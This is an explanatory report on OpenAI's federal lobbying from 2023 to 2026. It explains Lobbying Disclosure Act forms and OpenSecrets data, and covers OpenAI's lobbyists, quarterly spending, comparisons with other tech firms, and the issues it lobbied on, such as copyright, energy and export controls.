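# OpenAI's federal lobbying record, 2023 to 2026

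## How is federal lobbying recorded, and what does OpenSecrets add?

OpenAI, based in San Francisco, makes ChatGPT and the GPT series of AI models. Its lobbying draws attention because Congress is still deciding whether and how to regulate such models, and because the spending has grown fast. The company registered its first federal lobbyists in autumn 2023 and reported spending $1.2 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to CNBC figures in Quartz (2026).

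Federal lobbying figures come from forms that lobbyists must file under the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) of 1995. OpenSecrets, a Washington nonprofit, compiles the forms into searchable totals and profiles. The figures are easy to misread, mostly because the law's definition of lobbying differs from the everyday one.

### Who must register

The *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), issued jointly by the Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate, defines a lobbyist as someone who is paid by a client, makes more than one lobbying contact for that client, and spends at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying over a three-month period. A company whose own employees lobby for it does not have to register if its lobbying costs are $16,000 or less a quarter. An outside law or lobbying firm does not have to register for a client that pays it $3,500 or less a quarter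 for lobbying. Anyone over these limits has 45 days to register.

OpenAI spends more than fifty times the in-house threshold, so whether its employees count as lobbyists depends on their lobbying contacts and whether they meet the 20 percent test. People can do lobbying work without meeting both tests. In one example from the guidance, two lawyers at a firm work for the same client. The first makes lobbying contacts but spends only 15 percent of her time on lobbying, while the second spends 25 percent of his time on it but makes no contacts. Neither is a lobbyist, so the firm need not register, however much the client pays.

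A lobbying contact is any spoken, written or electronic message to a covered official, on a client's behalf, about legislation, regulation, a federal program or a nomination. Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, the president, everyone in the Executive Office of the President, the heads and senior appointees of agencies, and the lower-ranking political appointees known as Schedule C employees. Most career civil servants are not covered, so an OpenAI employee's meetings with career engineers at the Commerce Department would generally not count as lobbying contacts.

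The Act does not treat every communication with officials as a lobbying contact. It exempts testimony before a congressional committee, written material for the hearing record, speeches and publications open to the public, written answers to an official's request for specific information, comments that an agency solicits through the Federal Register, and anything a subpoena compels. Senate subcommittee testimony by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in May 2023 was therefore exempt, as is a policy paper on OpenAI's website. A company's total can still include the cost of exempt communications that support a later approach to an official, because they then count as lobbying activity, the Act's wider term for contacts plus the preparation behind them.

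### The two forms

Form LD-1 is the federal lobbying registration form. Akin Gump's *Lobbying Registration* (2023) shows that the law firm, Akin Gump Strauss Hauer & Feld, registered to lobby for OpenAI effective November 21, 2023. It lists four lobbyists, the government posts three of them had held, and three issue codes (three-letter labels for broad subjects): CPI (computer industry), SCI (science and technology) and CSP (consumer issues). The specific subject is listed as "Legislation and regulation related to artificial intelligence." An LD-1 records what the filer expects to do and has no line for the fee.

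Registrants report their lobbying and the money involved on form LD-2, a quarterly report due 20 days after the quarter ends. They must keep filing until they formally end their registration, even for quarters in which they did no lobbying.

OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) is its LD-2 for the last quarter of 2025. Lines 1 to 7 identify the filer, OpenAI OpCo, LLC, which appears as both registrant and client because it lobbies for itself. Lines 8 to 11 give the period and have boxes for an amendment, a termination or a quarter without lobbying. Outside firms report their income on line 12, and companies report their expenses on line 13, where OpenAI entered $890,000. The form asks for a good-faith estimate to the nearest $10,000. Line 14 is for the accounting method. Nicole Diaz signed the report on January 20, 2026, the day it was due.

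Lines 15 to 19 repeat for every issue code, and OpenAI used three:

| Issue code | Specific issues | Bodies contacted | Lobbyists |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPI (computer industry) | Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright | Senate, House, White House Office | Meghan Dorn, Justin Oswald, Chan Park, Matt Rimkunas |
| CPT (copyright, patent, trademark) | Artificial intelligence, copyright | Senate, House | Dorn, Rimkunas |
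| SCI (science and technology) | Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, privacy | Senate, House, White House Office, Commerce Department, Labor Department | Dorn, Oswald, Park, Rimkunas |

The remaining lines are for foreign interests, changes to the registration and lobbyists' criminal convictions. The space for former government posts is blank beside all four names, but this doesn't show that the four never held any, because a filer has to state past posts only when it first lists a lobbyist for a client.

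The form has no line for the position a lobbyist took. It shows that Dorn and Rimkunas lobbied Congress on copyright, but not what they wanted Congress to do. It also doesn't divide the $890,000 by subject, or between Congress and the executive branch, and it has no space for the names of the officials or the number of meetings. The Labor Department appears only under SCI, where none of the four listed subjects is about jobs, so the reason for that contact can only be guessed.

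Commentators tend to infer the position that the filings omit. The Revolving Door Project (2026), a group that campaigns against corporate influence in government, writes that OpenAI spent $1.02 million in the first quarter of 2026 on lobbying Congress "to stymie regulation." The amount is on record, but the purpose is the group's inference and can't be checked against an LD-2.

The form allowed OpenAI to disclose more than it did. The Clerk and the Secretary read the Act as requiring a bill number whenever the lobbying concerns a bill, plus enough description for a reader to understand the issue without looking up the bill. OpenAI listed no bills, so either its lobbyists discussed no particular bill in those three months or the report does not follow the guidance.

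Other AI companies file longer entries. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter of 2026, signed by Anthony Cimino, has seven issue codes and lists twelve bills by number under CPI alone, including the Chip Security Act and the GUARD Act. This detail is far more useful to anyone tracking a bill. But the entries mostly end in phrases such as "provisions related to Artificial Intelligence," and it is as unclear as on OpenAI's form whether the company wanted any of the twelve bills to pass.

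### Three ways to add up the money

The method a filer ticks on line 14 determines which spending the total includes. Method A uses the LDA's own definitions. Method B is for charities and other organizations that already report their lobbying to the tax authorities under section 6033(b)(8) of the tax code. Method C is for businesses and trade associations subject to section 162(e), which stops them from deducting lobbying costs. A for-profit company such as OpenAI OpCo chooses between A and C.

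The tax code's definition of lobbying covers more kinds of activity than the LDA's, but fewer executive branch officials. A company using the tax definition (Method C) must include spending on state and local lobbying and on grassroots campaigns, which urge the public to press lawmakers. If two companies each spend $600,000 lobbying Congress and $300,000 lobbying the California legislature, the one using the LDA definition (Method A) reports $600,000 and the one using Method C reports $900,000. In a ranking of federal lobbying, the second company would appear to spend 50 percent more than the first.

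A company that elects a tax-code method must keep it for the whole calendar year but may change afterwards, so a jump between December and January can result from a change in accounting method. Under Method A, the Clerk of the House accepts an estimate based on staff members' records of their time, or the entire budget of a Washington office as a stand-in for lobbying costs. ProPublica, which runs its own lobbying database, notes that some filers include state lobbying or legal work that does not belong in the report. Anyone ranking OpenAI against Meta or Anthropic should first compare line 14 on each company's form, and even then small differences mean little.

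### Counting twice, and counting too little

A company with in-house lobbyists must include everything it pays to outside firms in its reported total, whether or not those firms also file reports. It must also include the part of its trade association dues that pays for lobbying. The outside firm reports its fee as income on a separate LD-2, so the same money is reported twice. In an example from the guidance, a trade association spends $10,000 on its own employees' lobbying and $7,000 on a firm, so its expenses are $17,000. Adding the firm's reported income to that total gives $24,000, which counts the $7,000 twice.

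The anonymous research site Ithildin makes this mistake with OpenAI. It adds three firms' fees to the roughly $5.01 million in OpenAI's own reports and gets $6.95 million, which is about 39 percent too high if OpenAI followed the guidance. The firms' reports are still useful because a company lists only its own employees as lobbyists. The names of outside lobbyists and the subjects they worked on appear only in their firms' reports.

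A corporate group's lobbying spending may be spread across several filers, because each subsidiary that employs lobbyists normally decides for itself whether it has to register, and the Act makes no express provision for a combined report. Fortune (2026) reports that Alphabet, which files through subsidiaries such as Google and YouTube, spent $4.13 million in the first quarter of 2026. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) gives $2.9 million for Google in the same quarter. The most likely explanation is that the two outlets added up different filers.

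### What OpenSecrets does with the forms

OpenSecrets grew out of the Center for Responsive Politics, which two former senators founded in 1983. OpenSecrets' *2025 Annual Report* puts the organization's holdings at 525 million records. Much of the value comes from making names consistent. The Sunlight Foundation's *Lobbying Methodology*, an older account by a transparency group that reused the data, describes how the center cleaned the Senate's records and standardized the names of people and organizations to match its campaign finance data. A user can then look up a client's yearly total, outside firms and lobbyists together, and check the lobbyists against a database of people who have moved between government and lobbying.

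OpenSecrets stores a lobbying firm's income and a company's lobbying expenses in a single "Amount" field, which can lead users to count the same money twice. In *Income vs Expenses*, a thread on OpenSecrets' data forum, Bach (2025) asked how to tell the two apart. Dan Auble, a senior researcher at OpenSecrets, replied that one field shows whether a lobbying firm filed the report and another lets users filter out the duplicated amounts. The yearly total is the sum of all four quarterly reports.

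Bach also asked how much a company spends on one issue. Auble answered that nobody can calculate this accurately, since most reports list several issues without dividing the spending among them. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, with OpenAI and Anthropic among the biggest increases. The forms don't list a separate amount for AI, so an estimate like this depends on a rule for deciding which reports, or what part of each, to count.

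Counting people is safer, though AI has no issue code, so filers mention it in the free text under a broader code. For *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), of the consumer group Public Citizen, searched that text for terms such as artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles and data centers. They found 3,570 lobbyists who reported such work at least once in 2025, or 26 percent of the 13,699 federal lobbyists in OpenSecrets' count. They warn that a word search misses a lobbyist who worked on data centers but wrote "energy infrastructure." The method also gives a lobbyist who raised AI once the same weight as one who did nothing else all year.

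### What stays off the forms

State lobbying is the largest omission from the federal record for OpenAI, whose home state writes AI laws. Method A excludes it from the total, and Method C includes it without identifying it separately, so the federal form never shows how much was spent in each state. The details are in state records. For example, a statement that OpenAI (2026) filed in California in January lists the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, which OpenAI sponsors.

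The LD-2 total also excludes spending on elections, including money for super PACs (committees that may spend unlimited sums on campaigns). Registrants and their lobbyists report contributions to federal candidates and parties, and some related payments, on a separate form filed twice a year, the LD-203. The LD-2 total leaves out most advertising too. If a company on Method A plans a campaign that urges voters to call their representatives, the planning can count as a lobbying expense, but the fees for placing the advertisements do not.

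Companies report the cost of lobbying by staff who spend less than 20 percent of their time on it, but do not name those staff as lobbyists. The guidance gives the example of a chief executive who flies to Washington to see an official about a contract. The company reports the plane ticket and a share of the executive's salary, but does not list the executive as a lobbyist. Altman's private meetings with senators would be reported the same way if they took up less than 20 percent of his time. Outside advisers can be even harder to track. Bloomberg Government notes that the filings omit the work of advisers who avoid the lobbyist label.

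OpenAI belongs to the Data Center Coalition, whose lobbyists approached the White House about data centers in 2025, as Tanglis and O'Grady report. Those filings list the coalition as the client, and they have to name a member only if it gives more than $5,000 in a quarter towards the lobbying and helps to direct it. The coalition also has a consultant in the stakeholder process of PJM Interconnection, which runs the wholesale electricity market for all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C. Tanglis and O'Grady count this among the efforts that will not appear in lobbying data.

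Few people check whether the filings are complete. The Clerk and the Secretary review them but cannot enforce the Act, which is the job of the US Attorney for the District of Columbia. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, examines compliance every year, most recently in *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026). Its mandate does not require it to look for people who failed to register, or to test whether registrants reported all their lobbying.

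## Who has lobbied for OpenAI, and how much has it spent?

OpenAI paid for help in dealing with Congress months before it had a registered lobbyist, so the federal record starts later than that work. The law firm DLA Piper helped Altman prepare for his Senate testimony in May 2023, according to *OpenAI registers to lobby*, an edition of Politico's lobbying newsletter (Oprysko, Fuchs and colleagues, 2023). The work probably didn't require registration, because testimony is exempt.

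### The first registrations

OpenAI's registered lobbying began on October 2, 2023, with Tony Samp and Steven Phillips of DLA Piper. Samp had been the founding director of the Senate's AI Working Group and, according to ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a senior policy adviser to Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat.

Chan Park, OpenAI's first in-house lobbyist, started a day later, having just joined the company as head of US policy and partnerships. He had worked in Congress for eight years, where he was an attorney on the Senate Judiciary Committee, one of whose subcommittees heard Altman's testimony. He then lobbied at the firm Monument Advocacy and, from 2019, for Microsoft.

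Oprysko and colleagues reported the new filings on November 17, 2023, the day OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive, though he returned within a week. The 45-day registration limit gave DLA Piper until November 16 and Park until November 17, so the delay was normal. OpenAI was still advertising for someone to lead its work with Congress.

### The outside firms

Three more firms registered over the following year:

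| Firm | Effective date | Lobbyists and their main former posts |
|---|---|---|
| DLA Piper | October 2, 2023 | Tony Samp (adviser to Senator Heinrich, Democrat); Steven Phillips |
| Akin Gump | November 21, 2023 | Ed Pagano (chief of staff to Senator Leahy, Democrat, then Senate liaison in the Obama White House); Reginald Babin (chief counsel to Senator Schumer, Democrat); Casey Higgins (policy assistant and trade counsel to House Speaker Ryan, Republican); Hans Rickhoff |
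| Hogan Lovells | January 11, 2024 | Norm Coleman (Republican senator, 2003 to 2009) |
| Miller Strategies | November 11, 2024 | Jeff Miller; Jonathan Hiler (director of legislative affairs for Vice President Pence, legislative director for Senator Cotton, both Republicans) |

Akin Gump started working for OpenAI four days after Altman's removal, when Democrats held the White House and the Senate. Until 2022, Babin had worked for Schumer, the Senate majority leader.

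Miller Strategies started working for OpenAI six days after Donald Trump won the presidential election of November 5, 2024. Its registration lists no former government post for Jeff Miller, but the form covers only such posts. Oprysko and colleagues describe him as a longtime confidant of the former Republican House speaker Kevin McCarthy and a major fundraiser for the party. The timing suggests that OpenAI wanted better access to the incoming administration, but the form can't confirm this, and the company and the firm may have been talking before the vote. OpenAI also had some Republican contacts through Higgins and Coleman before it hired the firm. The Revolving Door Project notes that Miller Strategies was still working for OpenAI in the first quarter of 2026.

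Hogan Lovells may have done little lobbying for OpenAI. Ithildin's *OpenAI*, which lists the firms' fees, includes a registration for Hogan Lovells but no fees. Coleman signed the registration form on March 8, 2024, 57 days after its effective date, so either the firm registered late or the form is a corrected version of an earlier one.

Mercury Public Affairs may be a fifth firm. Congress.wiki lists it as lobbying for a client called "Open AI," with Cheri Bustos, a former Democratic congresswoman, as the lobbyist. It is unconfirmed whether this client is the same company. The spelling doesn't settle it, because firms write OpenAI's name differently. Miller Strategies uses "OpenAI," and the other firms use "OpenAI OpCo, LLC." The client's address on Mercury's registration would settle it.

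### The in-house team

OpenAI's own team grew from one lobbyist to four in about two years. By the last quarter of 2025, it listed Meghan Dorn, Justin Oswald and Matt Rimkunas alongside Park.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, is not on that form. He may still have taken part in the company's lobbying, since the form leaves out staff who don't meet both tests for a lobbyist.

Altman isn't listed on the form either, but he does meet officials. After Trump signed an executive order on AI on June 2, 2026, an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that Altman would meet administration officials and lawmakers of both parties, according to the Revolving Door Project. OpenAI should include the cost of any lobbying at those meetings in its report for the second quarter of 2026.

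### Spending by quarter

OpenAI's reported spending rose in eight of the ten quarters after its first report. Ithildin is the only source here for the seven quarters up to mid-2025. Its figure for the third quarter of 2025 matches the amount given by Legis1, a site that tracks Congress, and its fourth-quarter figure matches OpenAI's own form. The 2026 figures come from the Revolving Door Project and, for the second quarter, from CNBC's count, as reported in Quartz.

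| Quarter | Reported spending | Change from previous quarter | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2023 | $260,000 | – | Ithildin |
| Q1 2024 | $340,000 | +31% | Ithildin |
| Q2 2024 | $480,000 (amended) | +41% | Ithildin |
| Q3 2024 | $430,000 | −10% | Ithildin |
| Q4 2024 | $510,000 | +19% | Ithildin |
| Q1 2025 | $560,000 (amended) | +10% | Ithildin |
| Q2 2025 | $620,000 | +11% | Ithildin |
| Q3 2025 | $920,000 | +48% | Legis1, Ithildin |
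| Q4 2025 | $890,000 | −3% | OpenAI |
| Q1 2026 | $1.02 million | +15% | Revolving Door Project |
| Q2 2026 | $1.2 million | +18% | Quartz |

OpenAI spent $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and $2.99 million in 2025. Its total from 2023 through the first half of 2026 was $7.23 million. OpenAI amended two of its reports, so articles written before the corrections may give different amounts for those quarters.

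OpenAI's lobbying spending grew quickly but steadily, with no sudden surge in 2024. The company spent $260,000 in its first three months of lobbying, in 2023, which is a pace of $1.04 million a year. It spent $1.76 million in 2024, or 1.7 times that pace, and its 2025 spending was 1.7 times the 2024 total. The first ratio may be slightly too high, because a company probably spends less while it is still hiring lobbyists. Press coverage often describes the 2024 increase as sevenfold, but that compares twelve months of lobbying with three.

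OpenAI's lobbying spending grew a little faster in the first half of 2026, reaching $2.22 million, 1.9 times the $1.18 million it spent in the first half of 2025.

### Why published totals disagree

The *Financial Times* reportedly put OpenAI's lobbying spending at $380,000 for 2023 and $1.8 million for the first half of 2025. Those figures are $120,000 and about $620,000 higher than OpenAI itself reported. The newspaper may have added the outside firms' fees to OpenAI's totals, which should already include them.

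According to Ithildin, OpenAI paid DLA Piper $50,000 to $90,000 a quarter, Akin Gump $80,000, and Miller Strategies $80,000 to $150,000 from the end of 2024.

Only DLA Piper and Akin Gump were working for OpenAI in 2023. Akin Gump's fees through 2025 total $670,000. Eight full quarters at $80,000 account for $640,000 of that, which leaves $30,000 for the last weeks of 2023. With DLA Piper's fee, the two firms would have received between $80,000 and $120,000 that year. The gap to be explained is $120,000, the top of that range.

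For the first half of 2025, two quarters of fees come to:

- $100,000 to $180,000 for DLA Piper
- $160,000 for Akin Gump
- $230,000 to $300,000 for Miller Strategies. (The firm received $680,000 over five quarters and never more than $150,000 in one, so any two quarters must add up to at least $230,000.)

That makes a total of $490,000 to $640,000, and the gap of about $620,000 again falls within the range. Double counting is therefore enough to explain both discrepancies, though the ranges are too wide to prove that the newspaper double counted.

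The *Financial Times* seems to have used a different method in 2026. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of its reporting, gives $2.22 million for the first half of the year and says OpenAI's spending nearly doubled. Both statements fit OpenAI's own reports with no fees added. Comparing the $2.22 million with the newspaper's earlier $1.8 million would suggest an increase of 23 percent, but the like-for-like increase was 88 percent.

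If OpenAI followed the guidance, about $1.94 million of the $5.01 million it reported through 2025 went to the three firms, and the other $3.07 million or so paid for its own staff and for costs such as trade association dues. Legis1 is therefore probably wrong to describe the $920,000 for the third quarter of 2025 as "in-house" spending.

OpenAI's own costs also account for most of the jump in that quarter. Its spending rose by $300,000, but the firms' combined fees could have risen by at most $110,000, from the bottom of Ithildin's ranges to the top. At least $190,000 of the increase must have come from other costs, such as staff or dues.

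### The third quarter of 2026

OpenAI spent more than $1.2 million in the third quarter of 2026, though the exact amount is less certain than for earlier quarters. The Albanian news site 24 Orë's *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026) reports that OpenAI, its rival Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia each set a record and together spent nearly $6 million. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, puts the three companies' total higher, at about $7.5 million, 22 percent more than in the second quarter.

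POGO's number probably includes outside firms' fees. An increase of 22 percent to $7.5 million implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026), OpenAI reported $1.2 million for that quarter, Anthropic reported $1.97 million, and Nvidia spent less than Anthropic. The three companies' own reports therefore total at most about $5.1 million, $1 million less than the $6.1 million implied by POGO's number. The total in 24 Orë is the better match for the table above.

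That total also means OpenAI spent less than about $2.7 million, because Anthropic's record must be above $1.97 million and Nvidia's above the $1.3 million it spent in the first quarter. If spending at all three companies grew at a similar rate, a rough estimate for OpenAI is $1.5 million. For 2026 to be a third year of 1.7-fold growth, OpenAI would have to spend about $1.43 million in each of the last two quarters.

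### Compared with other companies

OpenAI still spends little on lobbying compared with the largest technology companies. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026) gives the 2025 totals below for those companies, citing Bloomberg. The first-quarter 2026 figures come from a list published by Tech Oversight (2026), a group critical of the industry, which took it from the campaign finance reform group Issue One. The half-year figures come from Digi.no and Quartz.

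| Company | 2025 | Q1 2026 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.29 million | $7.1 million | – |
| Amazon | $17.89 million | – | – |
| Alphabet (Google) | $13.10 million | $4.1 million | about $6.5 million (Google) |
| Microsoft | – | $2.6 million | about $5 million |
| Nvidia | $4.9 million | $1.3 million | – |
| Anthropic | – | $1.6 million | $3.53 million |
| OpenAI | $2.99 million | $1.0 million | $2.22 million |

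In 2025 Meta spent almost nine times as much on lobbying as OpenAI, Amazon six times as much and Alphabet more than four times. Amazon's *LD-2 Disclosure Form* (2026) shows $4.59 million for the last quarter of 2025 alone, more than OpenAI spent all year. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) puts the combined spending of major technology, social media and AI companies at $20 million for the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI spent about 5 percent of that.

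The half-year figure in Alphabet's row probably covers only Google's own filings, so it can't be compared with the $4.1 million for the first quarter.

Lobbying spending at some of the biggest companies is growing more slowly than at OpenAI. Digi.no reports that Google and Microsoft spent about as much in the first half of 2026 as in previous years. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter. That was the most of any Big Tech company but 17 percent less than Meta spent in the first quarter.

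Anthropic, the closest comparison because its main business is also AI models, now spends 59 percent more on lobbying than OpenAI. Its spending nearly tripled to $3.53 million in the first half of 2026, which implies roughly $1.2 million a year earlier, about the same as OpenAI spent then. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more in those six months than in all of 2025.

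Part of the reason may be that Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, was fighting the Pentagon over acceptable military uses of its models. Axios found that the subjects of Anthropic's first-quarter lobbying included defense procurement, supply chain risk and "acceptable use policy."

The number of lobbyists follows a similar pattern. Fortune reports that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI had a combined 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026. Alphabet had 88 and Meta had 86, which leaves 133 for the other four companies. These counts almost certainly include people at outside firms, who often work for many clients at once.

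## What has OpenAI lobbied on?

The early filings on OpenAI's lobbying named specific bills, but by late 2025 the company's own report listed only broad subjects such as artificial intelligence and copyright. OpenAI's policy papers are far more detailed and are the best guide to what its lobbyists probably want, though they can't prove that a lobbyist raised a particular request with a particular official.

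OpenAI's policy papers and its lobbying overlapped most in March 2025, when Lehane (2025) sent the company's proposals for a national AI Action Plan to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The proposals covered preemption (the displacement of state law by federal law), export controls, copyright, infrastructure and government use of AI. The submission answered a public request for comments, so it was not a lobbying contact. But Lehane also went to the White House that month to discuss a memo with the same five priorities, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), which cites Axios. Such a conversation would normally count as lobbying.

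### The bills of 2023 and 2024

ProPublica lists four bills from the reports of Tony Samp and Steven Phillips, OpenAI's lobbyists at DLA Piper. Legis1 lists four bills from OpenAI's own lobbying, two of which are also on ProPublica's list. The table also includes two bills that OpenAI publicly supported.

| Bill | What it would have done | Link to OpenAI | Furthest stage by January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
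| Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act | Ban deceptive AI-made audio and video of federal candidates | DLA Piper and OpenAI filings | Senate committee approval |
| AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act | Require risk assessments and transparency reports for some AI systems | DLA Piper and OpenAI filings | Senate committee approval |
| CREATE AI Act | Give researchers shared computing power and data | DLA Piper filings, public support | Senate committee approval |
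| Federal AI Risk Management Act | Make federal agencies follow the government's AI risk framework | DLA Piper filings | Introduced |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | Set rules for disclosing training data and how models work | OpenAI filings | Introduced |
| NO FAKES Act | Give people control over AI copies of their voice and likeness | OpenAI filings | Introduced |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Write the US AI Safety Institute into law | Public support | Senate committee approval |
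| AI Advancement and Reliability Act | Set up a federal center for AI research and standards | Public support | House committee approval |

None of the eight bills became law before that Congress ended on January 3, 2025, when unfinished bills lapsed. Some of their ideas returned in later bills. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists, for example, a new version of the NO FAKES Act, introduced in both chambers in 2025.

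Legis1 lists four bills as part of OpenAI's lobbying in the third quarter of 2025, but all four had lapsed by then. Either Legis1 combined subjects from several years of reports, or OpenAI left old entries on its form. The first is more likely because OpenAI's next quarterly report lists no bills.

OpenAI has publicly stated its position on some of the bills. *AI Lobby Expands* describes its support in 2024 for Senate bills on the shared research resource and the AI Safety Institute. *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025) adds the AI Advancement and Reliability Act. These three bills would have created or funded public institutions without putting new binding duties on AI developers, so OpenAI gave up little by supporting them. Its support is therefore poor evidence of how it viewed bills that would have imposed duties, such as the AI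 Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act. That bill would also have directed the government's standards agency to research ways of distinguishing human work from AI output, according to Inside Privacy's *U.S. Tech Legislative Regulatory Litigation Update Third Quarter 2024*.

The outside firms' descriptions of their lobbying are now as general as OpenAI's. According to the Revolving Door Project's summary of the first quarter of 2026, DLA Piper worked on "legislative and regulatory proposals and oversight" for AI, Miller Strategies on AI research and deployment, and Mercury Public Affairs, which the group counts as an OpenAI firm, on "AI policy issues." There were many bills they could have named. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half of them aimed at reducing harms from the technology.

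### Copyright

Copyright is the most specific subject in OpenAI's recent reports. OpenAI listed it under a separate issue code in its report for the last quarter of 2025, and Axios found it again in the report for the first quarter of 2026. Miller Strategies and Hogan Lovells also listed the copyright code when they registered, but neither firm described a copyright issue.

In its March 2025 submission, OpenAI says it wants to keep training its models on copyrighted works under fair use, the legal doctrine that allows some uses without the owner's permission. Lehane argues that the models learn patterns from the works and don't reproduce them for the public. He adds that Chinese developers will use the same material whatever the law says, so American companies would lose the AI race without fair use.

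In the submission, OpenAI asks the government to weigh in on court cases where "fundamental, pro-innovation principles are at risk." It also asks for help against foreign rules such as the European Union's, which let copyright owners opt out of having their works mined for data. It doesn't ask Congress for a new law, even though Lehane lists the United States among countries whose statutes do not clearly protect AI training.

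The music industry lobbies on the other side. Mitch Glazier, head of the Recording Industry Association of America, told Bloomberg Government that lower protection would mean "giving away American IP to the rest of the world." OpenAI says it is defending existing rights, while Glazier treats the same policy as a reduction in protection. OpenAI would need Congress to leave the law alone if the courts decide that training is fair use, and to change it if they decide it isn't.

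### Energy and data centers

OpenAI's reports use the phrase "cloud computing and infrastructure." This probably includes data centers, but OpenAI did not mention energy or use the energy code in its report for the last quarter of 2025.

The outside firms provide slightly more detail. Miller Strategies selected the energy issue code when it registered in 2024, but described the work only as "General issues related to artificial intelligence research and deployment." The Revolving Door Project reports that Akin Gump first registered to lobby on AI legislation and regulation, and had added data centers and workforce development by the first quarter of 2026. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Lobbying Hires Show Industry's All-Out Influence Approach* (2026) links OpenAI's recruitment of in-house staff from Meta, TikTok and Google to fights over data centers and energy use.

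OpenAI made its most detailed energy requests in a second submission to the White House science office, which Lehane (2025) signed on October 27, 2025. It proposed a national target of 100 gigawatts of new electricity capacity a year, nearly double what the United States added in 2024. According to OpenAI, the United States added 51 gigawatts that year and China added 429.

To reach that target, OpenAI asked the government to:

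- extend a tax credit for semiconductor factories to their suppliers, grid equipment, AI servers and AI data centers
- offer manufacturers grants, loans and loan guarantees, and build up a strategic reserve of copper, aluminum, rare earths and semiconductor materials
- speed up environmental reviews and permits, including those under the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act
- connect large power users to the grid sooner if they agree to cut their demand when supplies are tight.

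Some of these measures would help the wider grid, but OpenAI would also benefit directly. Its Stargate project, a plan to build large data centers in the United States, then had six announced sites, with nearly seven gigawatts of planned capacity and more than $400 billion of investment over three years. A tax credit that covered data centers could save the project a lot of money.

The tax credit would need a change in the law, but OpenAI's lobbying report for the same quarter does not list taxes as an issue or show any contact with the Treasury or the Energy Department. In the submission, OpenAI also endorses the SPEED Act, a bill to shorten environmental reviews, but the lobbying report does not mention the bill. OpenAI's lobbyists may not have raised these requests that quarter, or may have raised them under the heading of "infrastructure."

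The October submission also suggests a reason for OpenAI's otherwise unexplained contact with the Labor Department that quarter. Lehane proposed using federal workforce money to train electricians and other tradespeople to build data centers, and the Labor Department runs the main program he named. The lobbying report doesn't confirm that they discussed this.

Anthropic discloses more about its energy lobbying than OpenAI does. Its report for the second quarter of 2026 uses the energy issue code, describes the subject as "Artificial Intelligence Energy Infrastructure" and lists contacts with both chambers of Congress.

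### Chips and export controls

OpenAI's report for the last quarter of 2025 does not mention chips or export controls, the federal limits on selling advanced chips and related technology abroad. The Revolving Door Project's summaries of reports by OpenAI and its lobbying firms from 2023 through the first quarter of 2026 do not mention them either, but the evidence for those other quarters is weaker because summaries can leave things out. The report for the last quarter of 2025 does list the Commerce Department, which administers most of these controls, but the department also houses the government's main AI testing center, and OpenAI had business with both.

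Export controls were nonetheless one of the five headings in OpenAI's March 2025 submission. The Biden administration had just issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers and limited how much computing power most of them could buy. Lehane wanted to keep the tiers but change who was in them:

| Tier | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|
| I | Expand it to countries that commit to "democratic AI principles" and pose a low risk of passing chips to China, and remove national caps on computing power |
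| II | Limit it to countries with a history of letting controlled chips or other American technology reach China and its allies, and give them a way to qualify for Tier I |
| III | Keep strict controls on China and countries aligned with it, and possibly extend them to more chips and to chipmaking components |

The proposal would loosen controls for much of the world and keep or tighten them for China. This fits OpenAI's plans to build abroad. The Revolving Door Project notes that in May 2025, two months after the submission, the Stargate project expanded to a planned five-gigawatt campus in the United Arab Emirates, where OpenAI was due to receive the first gigawatt. The Biden rule had placed the Emirates in the middle tier. That same month, the Trump administration announced it would withdraw the rule, so the request to revise the tiers lost most of its purpose. OpenAI didn't repeat the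 request in its October submission, and asked only for easier export licensing for some safety research.

Anthropic, by contrast, lists export controls by name, along with the diffusion rule and two bills, the MATCH Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act. It also lists "distillation," training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Axios found that the companies' subjects also differed within the same quarter. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's included export controls, energy infrastructure and permitting, while OpenAI reported copyright, cybersecurity, and cloud computing and infrastructure.

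OpenAI's lobbyists may have worked on as many issues as those of companies with longer lists, because "artificial intelligence" can include almost any chip or energy policy that affects OpenAI. Counting how often each company mentions export controls would therefore measure how much detail it discloses more than how hard it lobbies.

### Preemption of state AI laws

Preemption of state laws is probably the most contested item on OpenAI's federal agenda, but the word "preemption" does not appear in its report for the last quarter of 2025, or in the summaries of its other reports and its outside firms' reports. Anthropic's much longer report doesn't use the word either. Both companies could have discussed state laws under broad headings such as AI legislation, so a keyword search of the filings can't show whether they did.

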